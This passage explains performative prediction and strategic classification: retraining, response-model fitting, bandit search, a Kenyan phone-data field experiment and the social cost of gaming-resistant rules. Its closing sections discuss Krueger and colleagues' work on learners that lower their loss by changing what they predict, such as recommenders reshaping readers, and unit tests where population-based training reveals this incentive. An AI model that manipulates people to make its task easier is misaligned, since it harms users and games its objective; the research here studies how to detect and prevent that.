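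Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by changing retraining in two ways. The designer retrains on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest batch, and then deploys a model picked at random from those produced this way. For strongly convex losses, after T rounds no single alternative would have beaten this mixture by more than roughly (log T)/T on the same data. The proof requires no assumption about how people respond, and it applies to any learning method whose average regret vanishes. In the earlier jumping example, the forecasts now settle at the optimum of one half instead of alternating forever. Randomising matters because a single stable model may not exist. Even when one does, finding it is PPAD-hard once ε exceeds γ/β_s, meaning that computer scientists know of no efficient method and doubt that one exists.

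This result compares the mixture with alternatives "on the same data", meaning the data that the mixture induced, so it doesn't account for the better data an alternative might have induced. Perdomo's earlier work showed that a stable solution can even have the highest possible performative risk, and Farina and Perdomo leave open which kinds of response would make stable models optimal.

Self-induced shift is often mixed with outside drift. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) treat each round's data as a mixture. A share w comes from an outside source that the model doesn't affect, and the rest comes from the distribution map. The condition for retraining loosens to ε < γ/((1 − w)β_s), where w is the smallest such share in any round. If half of the coin's tosses came from outside, each round would close 80% of the gap instead of 60%.

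The outside source creates a different difficulty because it moves the stable point. If the outside coin's chance of landing 1 rose by 0.1 per round, the stable point would rise by 0.0625 per round, and a forecaster who retrained on the last batch would always lag behind it. Lee and Zrnic show that the total excess loss, measured against the moving stable points, grows at most in proportion to the distance those points travel. Retraining therefore handles slow drift well and erratic change badly, though the model's own influence causes neither.

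### Responses with memory

Loan applicants who open credit cards to improve their scores under a bank's model still have those cards when the bank changes the model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, Tr(d; θ), which gives the next distribution from the current distribution d and the deployed model θ. If the designer keeps one model in place and the map is not too sensitive, the data settle into a distribution that depends only on that model. An optimal model is then one with the lowest long-run loss.

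Suppose the coin has inertia, so that after each forecast its chance of landing 1 moves only halfway towards 0.5 + 0.4θ. Retraining still brings the forecast towards 0.833, but each round closes 30% of the remaining gap instead of 60%.

Memory can prevent retraining from converging, not just slow it down. Brown and colleagues let ε limit the influence of both the old data and the new model, and their condition for convergence is ε(1 + β_s/γ) < 1. When γ and β_s are equal, ε has to be below one half, compared with below 1 without memory. They use an example to show that the stricter condition is sometimes necessary. The outcome in the example equals 1 + ε × (last outcome + forecast), and each round of retraining multiplies the change in the forecast by 2ε, so the forecasts grow without limit if ε is above one half. But the condition can also be too strict, since retraining still converges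 for the coin with inertia, whose ε of exactly one half is just outside the guarantee.

The simulation used three groups of 18,357 credit applicants. One group responded to the current model, and the others responded to the models from one and two rounds earlier. Waiting three rounds between updates, so that everyone could catch up, generally saved retraining effort but took longer overall. Even when responses are regular, people who learn about the model early can gain an advantage. At a moderate response strength, the quickest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds, and waiting reduced the gap only to 2.09%.

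Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to check whether a fixed transition map exists, let alone how sensitive it is. They recommend reading such theorems as a conditional guarantee that the common habit of retraining is sensible if the world does not react too strongly.

### Fitting a response model

Retraining never shows how the data would respond to an untried model. The plug-in procedure of Lin and Zrnic, introduced earlier with the coin, is designed to find this out. In general, the designer deploys varied models, chooses a family of possible responses, such as all straight lines, and fits its parameters to the data that follow. The designer can then compute the best model under the fitted response without further deployments.

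Lin and Zrnic mainly study what happens when the chosen family of response models is wrong. Suppose the coin's true chance of landing 1 is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.2θ², but the forecaster fits a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. With enough tosses at random forecasts, the fitted β approaches 0.25, and the best forecast under that line is 0.75, which has a true risk of 0.219. The true optimum is to announce 1, for a risk of 0.2. Plain retraining would have settled at 0.649, with a risk of 0.228. So even with the wrong response model, the forecaster closes about a third of the gap in risk between retraining and the optimum.

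Their general bound is

excess risk ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk under the best fit that unlimited data could give. The statistical error is the largest gap between the risk under that best fit and the risk under the fit to the data collected. The factor of 2 arises because the designer can both overrate the chosen model and underrate the true optimum, and each mistake is at most the sum of the two errors.

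For the curved coin, the misspecification error is 0.05, which occurs at θ = 1, where the line implies a risk of 0.25 and the true risk is 0.2. The bound therefore allows a long-run excess risk of 0.1, about five times the actual 0.019.

The statistical error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. After 100 tosses, the standard error of the coin's fitted β is about 0.08, and a forecaster whose estimate was off by that much would announce 0.63 or 0.99 instead of 0.75. After 10,000 tosses, the standard error is 0.008, and the forecaster would announce 0.73 or 0.77. This rate holds no matter how irregular the performative risk is, because the designer only has to estimate the parameters of the response.

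### Searching without a response model

A designer who distrusts every model of how the data respond can treat the choice of which model to deploy as a bandit problem. The designer learns how well each candidate performs by deploying it, and has to balance trying new candidates against reusing the best one found so far. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, point out that deployment provides more information than in a standard bandit problem, because the designer sees the data as well as the loss and can calculate how any other model would have scored on the same data. If the designer also knows a limit on how much the data can shift for a given change in the model, those scores give upper and lower bounds on the risk of undeployed models.

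Suppose a forecaster knows that β is at most 0.4 in size, announces 0.5, and sees the coin land 1 in 70% of tosses. Announcing 0 would have had an average loss of 0.7 on those tosses. Moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0 can change the coin's chance of landing 1 by at most 0.2, so the true risk of announcing 0 is at least 0.5. Announcing 0.5 has a risk of 0.25, so the forecaster can rule out 0 without trying it. Announcing 1 would have had an average loss of 0.3, so its true risk is between 0.1 and 0.5, and the forecaster has to try it to find out whether it is better than 0.5.

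This method has no misspecification error, but it learns very slowly when the model has many parameters. Lin and Zrnic give its excess risk as about n^(−1/(d+1)) for d parameters. The table compares the two rates for d = 10, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Observations | Plug-in statistical error, 1/√n | Bandit excess risk, n^(−1/11) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
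| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.28 |

Halving the error takes 4 times as much data with the plug-in method and 2,048 times as much with the bandit method. If misspecification added 0.1 to the plug-in method's risk, the bandit method would need around a hundred billion observations to match that risk.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the bandit method. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a bound with a slightly different exponent, −1/(d+2), and their d is a "zooming dimension", which can be much smaller than the number of parameters when few models come close to the best one. Their bound also improves as the response weakens. If the data did not respond at all, deploying more than once would only give the designer a larger sample.

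The plug-in rate also doesn't reflect the practical difficulty of collecting the data. Lin and Zrnic's protocol draws a new model for every observation, so 10,000 observations require 10,000 deployments. Someone forecasting coin tosses could do this easily, but a bank could not publish 10,000 random credit models, and its applicants would have no time to respond to each.

### How wrong a response model can be

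Lin and Zrnic describe a population in which most people respond predictably and a fraction p may respond in any way. If the response model captures the predictable majority, its misspecification, measured as the share of probability the model misplaces, is at most p. The excess risk from this source is at most 4p times the largest possible loss. With p at 5% and a largest loss of 1, this limit is 0.2. It holds even if the unpredictable 5% behave in the most damaging way possible, so a designer who models the shift as stochastic gets some of the protection of worst-case design without treating everyone as an adversary.

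The example assumes that the fit recovers the majority's behaviour, but the designer fits the response to everyone's data, and a small group with extreme reactions can pull an ordinary least-squares fit away from the majority. In a second example, the response model omits one feature that people can change. The error is proportional to how strongly that feature responds, so omitting a feature that few people alter does little harm.

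In Lin and Zrnic's simulations, the procedure behaved as the bound suggests. One set had 5 or 10 parameters and up to 50,000 samples, and fitted a linear response model. When the true response was also linear, the plug-in method's excess risk fell rapidly towards zero. When the true response included a squared term as well, the excess risk fell quickly and then levelled off, at a level that depended on the size of that term. Methods that searched without a response model improved slowly, and plain retraining soon stopped at a worse model. Results were similar in a second set, which simulated people who alter their features to raise their scores. There the response model was a best-response model of the kind used in strategic classification, and it assumed the wrong cost of altering features.

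The researchers wrote the true response themselves and made it differ only modestly from the fitted family, so these experiments support the method only for responses that a simple model nearly fits. The researchers also did not run the bandit algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues, so the comparison with it is based on theoretical rates. Lin and Zrnic concede that their approach may help little if a designer knows almost nothing about how the data arise, though they doubt that any method would do well in that position with a realistic amount of data.

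A more flexible response model reduces misspecification but needs more data. In *Adjusting Pretrained Backbones for Performativity*, Demirel, Kong and colleagues (2024) tried such a model with deep networks for images and text. They considered shifts that change how common each class is but not what its members look like. A small added network takes a summary of the deployed model, such as its accuracy on each class, and predicts the class proportions in the next round. Before the shift arrives, the system raises the scores of classes predicted to become more common and lowers the others. The large pretrained network stays unchanged, so the added network needs little data and still works when engineers swap in a better pretrained network.

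In tests by Demirel and colleagues, each new round of data over-represented the cases the current model found hard, imitating benchmarks whose makers keep adding difficult cases. The added network learned this pattern from a few rounds and greatly reduced the loss of accuracy after each deployment. A designer can therefore learn to anticipate an opponent that follows a fixed pattern. But the tests used simulated shifts, and the developer had to know in advance which summary of the model drove them. Demirel and colleagues also note that data sets seldom record which model was running during collection, and without that record nobody can learn how the data respond to the model.

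### What optimising does to the people predicted

Suppose the designer succeeds and finds the performative optimum. The population then lives with a model chosen partly for its effect on them. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, examine that effect for outcomes that, like a coin toss, can go only two ways. If p is the chance of a 1 after people have responded, the expected squared loss splits into two parts:

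(θ − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the forecast's error and the second is the uncertainty of the outcome. An ordinary forecaster can reduce only the error, but one whose announcements move p can also reduce the uncertainty by pushing p towards 0 or 1, and will accept some error to do so. At the coin's stable point of 0.833, the error is zero and the uncertainty is 0.139. At the optimum of 1, the error is 0.01 and the uncertainty is 0.09.

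In one of their illustrations, a company estimates how often its drug works, and a placebo effect makes the estimate partly self-fulfilling. Suppose the drug would cure 60% of patients, and the actual cure rate is 30% of the announced rate plus 70% of the original 60%. Under their formula, the best announcement is 67.5%, which raises the cure rate to 62.25%. If the company announced 60% instead, it would be exactly right and the cure rate would stay at 60%. Its loss would be 0.240, compared with 0.238 for the optimal announcement, so the company overstates the cure rate by more than five percentage points to reduce its loss by less than 1%.

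More patients recover, but the score does not depend on recovery. For a drug that would cure 40% of patients, the same formula gives an optimal announcement of 32.5%, which lowers the cure rate to 37.75%. The optimal announcement raises the cure rate if it starts above one half and lowers it if it starts below.

Optimisation does better when the response is self-negating. In a traffic example, a forecast that one road will be quieter draws drivers onto it. Tsoy and colleagues find that a forecaster who ignores this effect moves traffic further from its undisturbed pattern than one who optimises. The advantage depends on timing, though. If the forecaster updates faster than drivers can adapt and the response is strong, the optimal forecasts swing between the two roads, and so does the traffic.

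Their model is deliberately simple, with a straight-line response and one number to predict, and they expect it to apply mainly when responses are weak. The incentive it reveals is more general, since many losses contain a similar uncertainty term. A designer who learns the response in order to predict well therefore also learns how to make people more predictable, and the performative risk does not distinguish between predicting people better and making them easier to predict.

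### The objection that social behaviour fits no simple model

Critics from the social sciences doubt that there is a stable response to learn. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects that research on performative prediction treats the influence of predictions as a technical challenge. It argues that this influence is the basic condition of all applied machine learning, and that institutions should keep engaging with its effects instead of looking for an equilibrium. It cites the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, who showed that a formula for pricing options became more accurate because traders adopted it. A response model could also change the behaviour it describes. If applicants learned how a bank expected them to behave, they might behave differently, and the bank's model would be out of date.

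Lin and Zrnic accept much of this. They write that models of social behaviour are widely acknowledged to be simplistic, and their bound is meant to show that a simplistic model can still be useful. Such a model should be judged against the designer's other options. Plain retraining ignores how the data respond to the deployed model, a bandit search may not finish within the institution's lifetime, and a worst-case designer also has to make assumptions when choosing the uncertainty set. A bank may learn what its model is doing to people by engaging with them, but it still has to decide which model to deploy next.

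This reply works only if the misspecification is small, and the designer may be unable to tell whether it is. The forecaster who fits a straight line to the curved coin announces 0.75 and expects 68.75% of tosses to land 1. The line and the curve cross at 0.75, so the deployed forecast performs as expected and gives the forecaster no reason to suspect that announcing 1 would have been better. The exploratory tosses could reveal the curve, but only if the forecaster had made enough announcements near 1 and checked whether the line fitted them.

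## The case for modelling what people want

The forecaster who fitted a straight line to the curved coin was wrong about forecasts that nobody had tried. One remedy is to model why people respond to forecasts as they do. Suppose each toss is a person deciding whether to join a club, and θ is the announced forecast of the share who will join. Membership is worth 0.5 + 0.4θ, because people prefer a fuller club, and the cost of joining is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population. People join if the benefit exceeds the cost, so the share who join is 0.5 + 0.4θ, the same line as for the coin with β = 0.4. If the club then cuts its fee by 0.05, a forecaster who knows these motives can work out that the line rises to 0.55 + 0.4θ, while one who had only fitted the line to earlier tosses would need new data.

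Strategic classification applies this idea to people who change their features to suit a classifier. A loan applicant will go to some trouble to get the loan, but isn't trying to break the bank's model. A designer who knows how much trouble can ignore responses that would be more trouble than the loan is worth, while a designer who assumes the worst case might have to guard against them. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction with more structure. That structure comes from assumptions about what people want and how much trouble it takes them to get it.

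### A game in which the designer moves first

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that the number of books in the parents' home predicts how well a student does at school. If a school selected students this way, parents could fill an attic with unread books. The paper models the situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which assigns 1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to any set of features. Contestant sees f and changes the original features x to

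Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. This is the best response. Acceptance is worth 2 here, the difference between 1 and −1. People whom Jury would reject therefore move to the cheapest features that Jury accepts if this costs less than 2, and otherwise stay where they are.

Jury's payoff is the share of people for whom f(Δ(x)) = h(x), where h(x) is the correct decision for the original features. So the school wants to admit the students it would have admitted if nobody had bought extra books.

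Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice before the other responds. Jury chooses f knowing how people will respond to it, so Jury looks for the performative optimum rather than the stable point that a designer who only retrains would look for.

Some earlier research on spam and computer intrusion used zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues considered these a poor fit for their problem, because a good college and a good student both benefit when the college admits the student.

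### Raising the threshold

Suppose a bank gives its applicants scores spread evenly between 0 and 2, and those who score 1 or above would repay a loan. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising the score costs 2 per unit, so nobody will raise it by more than 0.5. Raising the score does not make anyone more likely to repay.

If the bank lends to everyone with a score of at least 1, applicants between 0.5 and 1 raise their scores to 1 and get loans they will not repay, so the bank misjudges 25% of applicants. If it sets the threshold at 1.5 instead, applicants between 1 and 1.5 raise their scores to 1.5. Those below 1 find this too expensive, so the bank makes no errors. However, a quarter of all applicants, all of them qualified, now have to pay for a higher score.

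The bank has to know how much it costs applicants to raise their scores. If the true cost is 4 per unit, applicants raise their scores by at most 0.25. A threshold of 1.5 then shuts out qualified applicants whose original scores are between 1 and 1.25, who make up 12.5% of all applicants. The damage can be much worse in other populations. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) proves that even a small error about the cost can make a classifier useless in the worst case.

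The example also assumes that everyone faces the same cost of raising their score. Suppose instead that the cost is 2 per unit for half the applicants and 4 for the other half. The bank then misclassifies at least 6.25% of applicants wherever it sets the threshold. At 1.25 it lends to some unqualified applicants with the lower cost, and at 1.5 it rejects some qualified applicants with the higher cost. A bank can therefore allow for gaming without losing accuracy if everyone's score shifts equally, but it cannot fully allow for differences in how easily people can game the score.

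### Computing the best rule

A single score makes the problem look simpler than it usually is. With many features, the designer has to decide which combinations to accept, while people look for the cheapest way into the accepted region. Hardt and colleagues show that this is manageable when costs are separable:

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Here the cost of a change depends on a value attached to the starting point and a value attached to the destination. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. Everyone who wants to get in will choose the cheapest accepted destination, so the school loses nothing by accepting every household whose books are worth at least that much. It then only has to choose that threshold. The algorithm works out which of the labelled examples would get in at each possible threshold after responding, and picks the threshold with the fewest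 errors.

The algorithm's accuracy is close to the highest possible when people respond to the rule, but that accuracy may be low. Under separable costs, the school ends up admitting everyone whose starting value c₁(x) is above some level. A feature that people can change for free doesn't affect that value, however well it predicted success before the school published its rule.

For general cost functions, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, even if the designer knows the correct decision for every person. This means that no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to cost functions that are the minimum of k separable ones, as when people have k different ways to change their features, but its running time grows exponentially with k.

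The researchers also tested the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their cost function approximated the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message. Removing a link to malware, for instance, defeats the purpose of the message. They allowed for errors in this cost function and for more or less gaming than the theory predicted. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when there was little gaming. Mixtures of the two classifiers often balanced accuracy and resistance to gaming well, which is useful to a designer who does not know how many people will game the system. But the researchers assumed the spammers' costs instead of measuring them.

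### The Kenya experiment

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured people's costs and then tested the resulting rules on people who had real money to gain. They worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and recruited 1,557 Kenyan adults who owned smartphones. Lenders in Kenya already used phone records to decide who got small loans, and 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Some borrowers had learned to game these systems. According to a Bloomberg report, one man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules and took $30,000 in a day.

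Participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of how they used their phones, such as the number of calls and texts, but not their content. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them.

#### Measuring what it costs to change

In some weeks, participants received a flat payment however they used their phones, so the researchers could see each person's normal behaviour. In other weeks, the researchers paid each participant to change one behaviour, and chose both the behaviour and the rate at random. One offer was 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to a limit. A few offers deducted money for each action, to see whether people would cut back.

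The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by d units costs cd²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A person who receives β per unit then gains most by choosing

d = β/c

and the random payments reveal c for each behaviour. The estimate was 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.48 for outgoing calls, measured in cents. A payment of one cent per action would therefore lead to about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complex measures, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts.

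Participants also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Self-reported technical skill explained only a small part of this, about a 9% difference on average. The researchers treated the rest as random variation that a rule has to withstand, like the differing costs among the bank's applicants.

#### Disclosing the rule

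In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings for being classed as a certain type of person, such as a high earner or someone with a high score on an intelligence test. The researchers compared two kinds of classification rule. The standard kind used LASSO, a common form of linear regression that shrinks the weights on features and drops the least useful. The strategy-robust kind minimised the expected error after people had responded to the rule. Each rule used at most three features. The researchers randomly assigned the target, the type of rule, and whether participants saw the rule. Those who saw it also got a calculator that showed how much they would earn for different behaviour.

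For income, the standard rule added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, deducted 0.395 for each outgoing text and added 0.065 for each incoming text. The robust rule still added 0.542 cents for each outgoing call but cut the deduction for each outgoing text to 0.107. It gave no weight to incoming texts and a small negative weight to evening texts, which were somewhat harder to change.

The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in the weekly payment, averaged over all targets. Average payments under the disclosed rules were between $3.50 and $4.

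| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Switching from a secret standard rule to a disclosed robust rule increased the error by only 9.3%, so the robust method avoided 59% of the increase. The standard errors of these three figures are 5.9, 4.2 and 18.7 percentage points, so the benefit is clear but its size is uncertain. An earlier version of the work, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), reported increases of 23% and 8%, using three targets instead of the full set.

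When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, its error was 5% lower, which could easily be chance (p = 0.495). When the rules were secret, the robust rule did slightly better, but this difference was also uncertain.

#### How far the result reaches

The model predicted the robust rule's error well ($4.02 predicted, $4.13 actual) but overestimated the error of the disclosed standard rule ($7.78 predicted, $4.64 actual). It was therefore accurate enough for choosing a better rule, but a bank that used it to estimate the damage from gaming would have been far too pessimistic. Prediction was also hard for any method in this setting, because phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence scores even when nobody had a reason to change it.

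Payments were only about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, and participants had only a week to respond to each rule. People with more to gain, or more time to learn from each other, might find easier methods. The researchers tried to allow for this by using focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each behaviour and discussing these methods with participants when they joined.

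Björkegren and colleagues used only simulations, based on the Kenyan estimates, to compare their method with retraining. Retraining performed almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, but then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence, retraining eventually did worse than never retraining.

Few institutions could run such an experiment before choosing a rule. The researchers therefore asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). In their online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimate how disclosed rules based on these guesses would have performed. For income, the guesses gave about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs gave, but for intelligence they gave none.

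The appendix also considers institutions that see each person only once, as when people apply for a single loan. The researchers estimated costs using one randomly chosen week of payments per participant. Averaged over many such draws, the estimates nearly matched those from the full data, though estimates from individual draws varied.

As of October 2025, Björkegren and colleagues knew of no other study that had estimated such a rule, deployed it and tested it against real gaming. The field evidence for strategic classification therefore comes mainly from one experiment, which used linear rules and small payments.

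### People who misjudge the rule or ignore it

The Kenyan participants did not behave like Contestant, who knows the classifier exactly and always finds the best response. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that assuming people behave like Contestant leads to fragile conclusions. If applicants did so in the bank example, a threshold of 1.5 would leave nobody with a score between 1 and 1.5, and a quarter of all applicants with exactly 1.5. Jagadeesan and her colleagues point out that real data often show no such jumps.

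The assumption also makes stable points look more secure than they are. If every applicant responds perfectly, a bank that deploys a threshold of 1.5 sees only unqualified people below 1 and only qualified people at 1.5 or above, so it has no reason to change the threshold. But if 1% of applicants never adjust their scores, some of them are qualified people with scores between 1 and 1.5, and the new data favour a threshold of 1. Once the bank lowers the threshold, unqualified applicants raise their scores to 1 and the bank has to move it again, so no threshold is stable. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this kind of failure occurs whenever a positive fraction of people is not perfectly strategic.

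Assuming perfect responses can also make the designer too strict. If fewer than half of the bank's applicants adjust their scores, the best threshold is 1, the same as if nobody did. Raising it would exclude more qualified people who do not adjust their scores than unqualified people who do.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which people still pursue their own ends but respond imperfectly, for example because they slightly misunderstand the rule. People's scores then spread out instead of piling up at the threshold. The Kenya experiment supports this compromise. When Björkegren and colleagues left unexplained differences between people out of their model, it predicted the errors of disclosed rules no better than if they had assumed that nobody would respond. Including too much variation made the predictions even worse. Much of the robust rule's benefit came from allowing for a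 moderate amount of variation.

People may also want different things. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* gives the example of medical testing. Some people with paid leave wanted a test to learn their health status, while some people on low incomes without leave avoided one because they feared losing income. A designer who assumed everyone wanted the same result would predict the wrong response for one of these groups. The framework allows for different aims, but the designer has to find out what they are.

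#### Keeping the rule secret

Hardt and colleagues argue that an institution can't rely on hiding its rule to prevent gaming, because rules leak, outsiders can often infer them from decisions, and regulators sometimes require disclosure. Secrecy also makes it harder to predict how people will respond, since they act on what they think the rule is.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme and colleagues study a designer who hides the rule but assumes that people respond as if they knew it. They show that this assumption can mislead the designer even when people's guesses are close to the truth. Suppose the bank keeps its threshold of 1.5 secret and applicants believe it is 1.25. Applicants between 0.75 and 1.25 raise their scores to 1.25, and those between 1.25 and 1.5 think they have already done enough, so the bank rejects both groups. It therefore rejects every qualified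 applicant who started below 1.5. These are 25% of all applicants, so the bank makes as many errors as it would with a public threshold of 1.

In Kenya, disclosure made behaviour more predictable. The share of measured changes in behaviour that went in the direction the rule rewarded was 38.5% when participants did not know the rule and 75.4% when they saw it. The secret robust rule still did no worse than the secret standard one, perhaps because it put less weight on behaviours that vary a lot. A secret rule designed for strategic behaviour is therefore not always harmful, but publishing it gives the designer a better reason to trust the model of how people will respond.

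### What a stricter rule costs qualified people

The bank's threshold of 1.5 eliminates errors by making qualified applicants pay for higher scores. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that more conservative decision rules benefit institutions at the expense of the people they classify. It defines the social burden as the average cost to a qualified person of getting accepted. The bank's error rate and the social burden both depend on the threshold.

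| Threshold | Applicants wrongly given loans | Average cost to a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 |
| 1.25 | 12.5% | 0.0625 |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0.25 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.25 removes half of the errors and imposes a quarter of the full burden on qualified applicants. Raising it from 1.25 to 1.5 removes the other half but adds three times as much burden. If each bad loan costs the bank 0.5, half of what a loan is worth to an applicant, then a threshold of 1.25 minimises the sum of the bank's losses and the qualified applicants' burden. The bank alone would choose 1.5, since it does not bear that burden.

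The burden is also unequal when some people find it harder to change their features. If raising a score by one unit takes 4 units of effort for one group and 2 for another, a threshold of 1.5 excludes a quarter of the first group's qualified members and none of the second's. The first group may have less money, time or information, which need not affect whether its members would repay.

Defenders of strategic classification can reply that their model at least makes this burden visible. A designer who has estimated how burdensome it is for people to change can include that burden in the objective, and the 2020 version of the Kenya paper has an optional term for this. But a profit-seeking firm has little reason to use it. Björkegren and colleagues note that such a firm, unlike someone concerned with social welfare, may be satisfied with a rule under which everyone wastes effort on gaming a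 test.

Robust rules do not always increase the burden, though. The bank has only one score, so it can only move the threshold, but the Kenyan rules could also shift weight away from behaviours that were easy to game. The estimated costs imply that participants who knew the standard income rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week, compared with about three fewer under the robust rule, which also predicted better.

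### Gaming and improvement

A loan applicant who pays off debts to raise a credit score may become a safer borrower, just as a student who studies for an exam may learn the subject. The discussion so far has left out this possibility by assuming that a higher score never makes anyone more likely to repay. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) calls a change an improvement if it raises the quality that the institution cares about, and gaming if it changes only the features that the institution sees.

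The difference affects which threshold the bank should choose. Suppose some share of every increase in an applicant's score reflects a real increase in the ability to repay. An applicant is qualified if the original score plus the real part of the increase is at least 1. The table shows the lowest threshold at which the bank makes no errors.

| Share of the increase that is real | Lowest threshold without errors | Applicants who end up qualified |
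|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 50% |
| Half | 1.25 | 62.5% |
| All | 1 | 75% |

If the whole increase is real, a threshold of 1 gives applicants between 0.5 and 1 a reason to become creditworthy. A bank that mistakes this for gaming and sets the threshold at 1.5 removes that reason, because qualifying is no longer worthwhile for applicants below 1. The original model of Hardt and colleagues would encourage this mistake because decisions in it are scored against people's original features, so every loan to an applicant who had improved would count as an error.

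Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who designs a classifier to encourage improvement has to solve a causal inference problem. Data collected before people had a reason to respond to the classifier show that homes with more books tend to have more successful students, but not whether buying books would help a child. A bank could learn more by publishing a threshold and checking whether the applicants who raised their scores to meet it repay their loans. But it would need their earlier scores, and it would lose money on bad loans if the increases came from gaming.

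Later models separate what the institution sees from what it wants to know. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), for example, gives each person an observed score and a hidden qualification. The Kenya experiment could not test for improvement, because participants' incomes and intelligence scores were fixed in the data before the rewards began, and sending fewer texts could not change them. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their model does not cover behaviour that causes the outcome, such as studying for a test, though they thought it could be extended.

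Even a bank that knows which changes are real improvements may not encourage them. If every increase in score is a real improvement, the bank makes no errors at any threshold between 1 and 1.5. Three quarters of applicants end up able to repay a loan at a threshold of 1, but only half do at 1.5. A bank that judges its classifier by accuracy alone has no reason to prefer the lower threshold.

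## Whether a system should be free to profit from the shift it causes

When β is 0.4, announcing 1 has the lowest performative risk only because the announcement makes the coin land 1 nine times in ten. Designers who guard against the worst case, fit a response model or study people's motives would all take this gain if they were sure of it. They all want the model with the lowest loss but disagree about how to find it.

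Biasing a coin to make its tosses easier to predict is harmless. Doing the same to people is more worrying. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks on political articles can improve its score by learning what readers like, or by changing readers so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the second method a form of cheating, because the system has changed the task instead of solving it. In principle, a designer could penalise every way of changing a reader, but they consider this intractable. They propose managing the incentives that training creates, so that the system gains nothing by changing its readers.

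### How training hides an incentive

In their terms, an incentive is present when some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would adopt that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually adopts the behaviour. It may not pursue even a revealed incentive, for instance because it is too hard to predict which articles will drive away the readers whose clicks are hardest to guess.

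Engineers hide incentives routinely. A model would score better if it memorised the test set, so they keep the test set out of training.

In the coin example, the forecaster has an incentive to announce 1 however it works. Plain retraining hides this incentive because the forecaster fits each batch of tosses as if nothing could change them, and so settles at 0.833. Trying many forecasts and keeping the one with the lowest loss reveals it. An engineer could switch from retraining to this kind of search without changing the loss function, and end up with a system that steers what it predicts. Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to show that this can happen.

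### The two unit tests

In the supervised test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the current loss and removes the next round's loss on the other number. Over many rounds, this lowers the total loss whenever that number's variance exceeds 0.25, but a learner that predicts this way fails the test.

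The other test is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so steady cooperation earns 0 a round and steady defection earns −0.5. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, which should make the agent defect. Defection is the correct behaviour here because an agent that cooperates is giving up current reward to influence its own future data, which the designer meant to prevent.

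Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training (PBT), which engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. PBT trains many learners in parallel and, after a fixed number of steps called the interval, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts the settings. Each learner is still as short-sighted as before, but one that happens to keep cooperating has a higher reward when PBT compares the learners, so PBT copies it.

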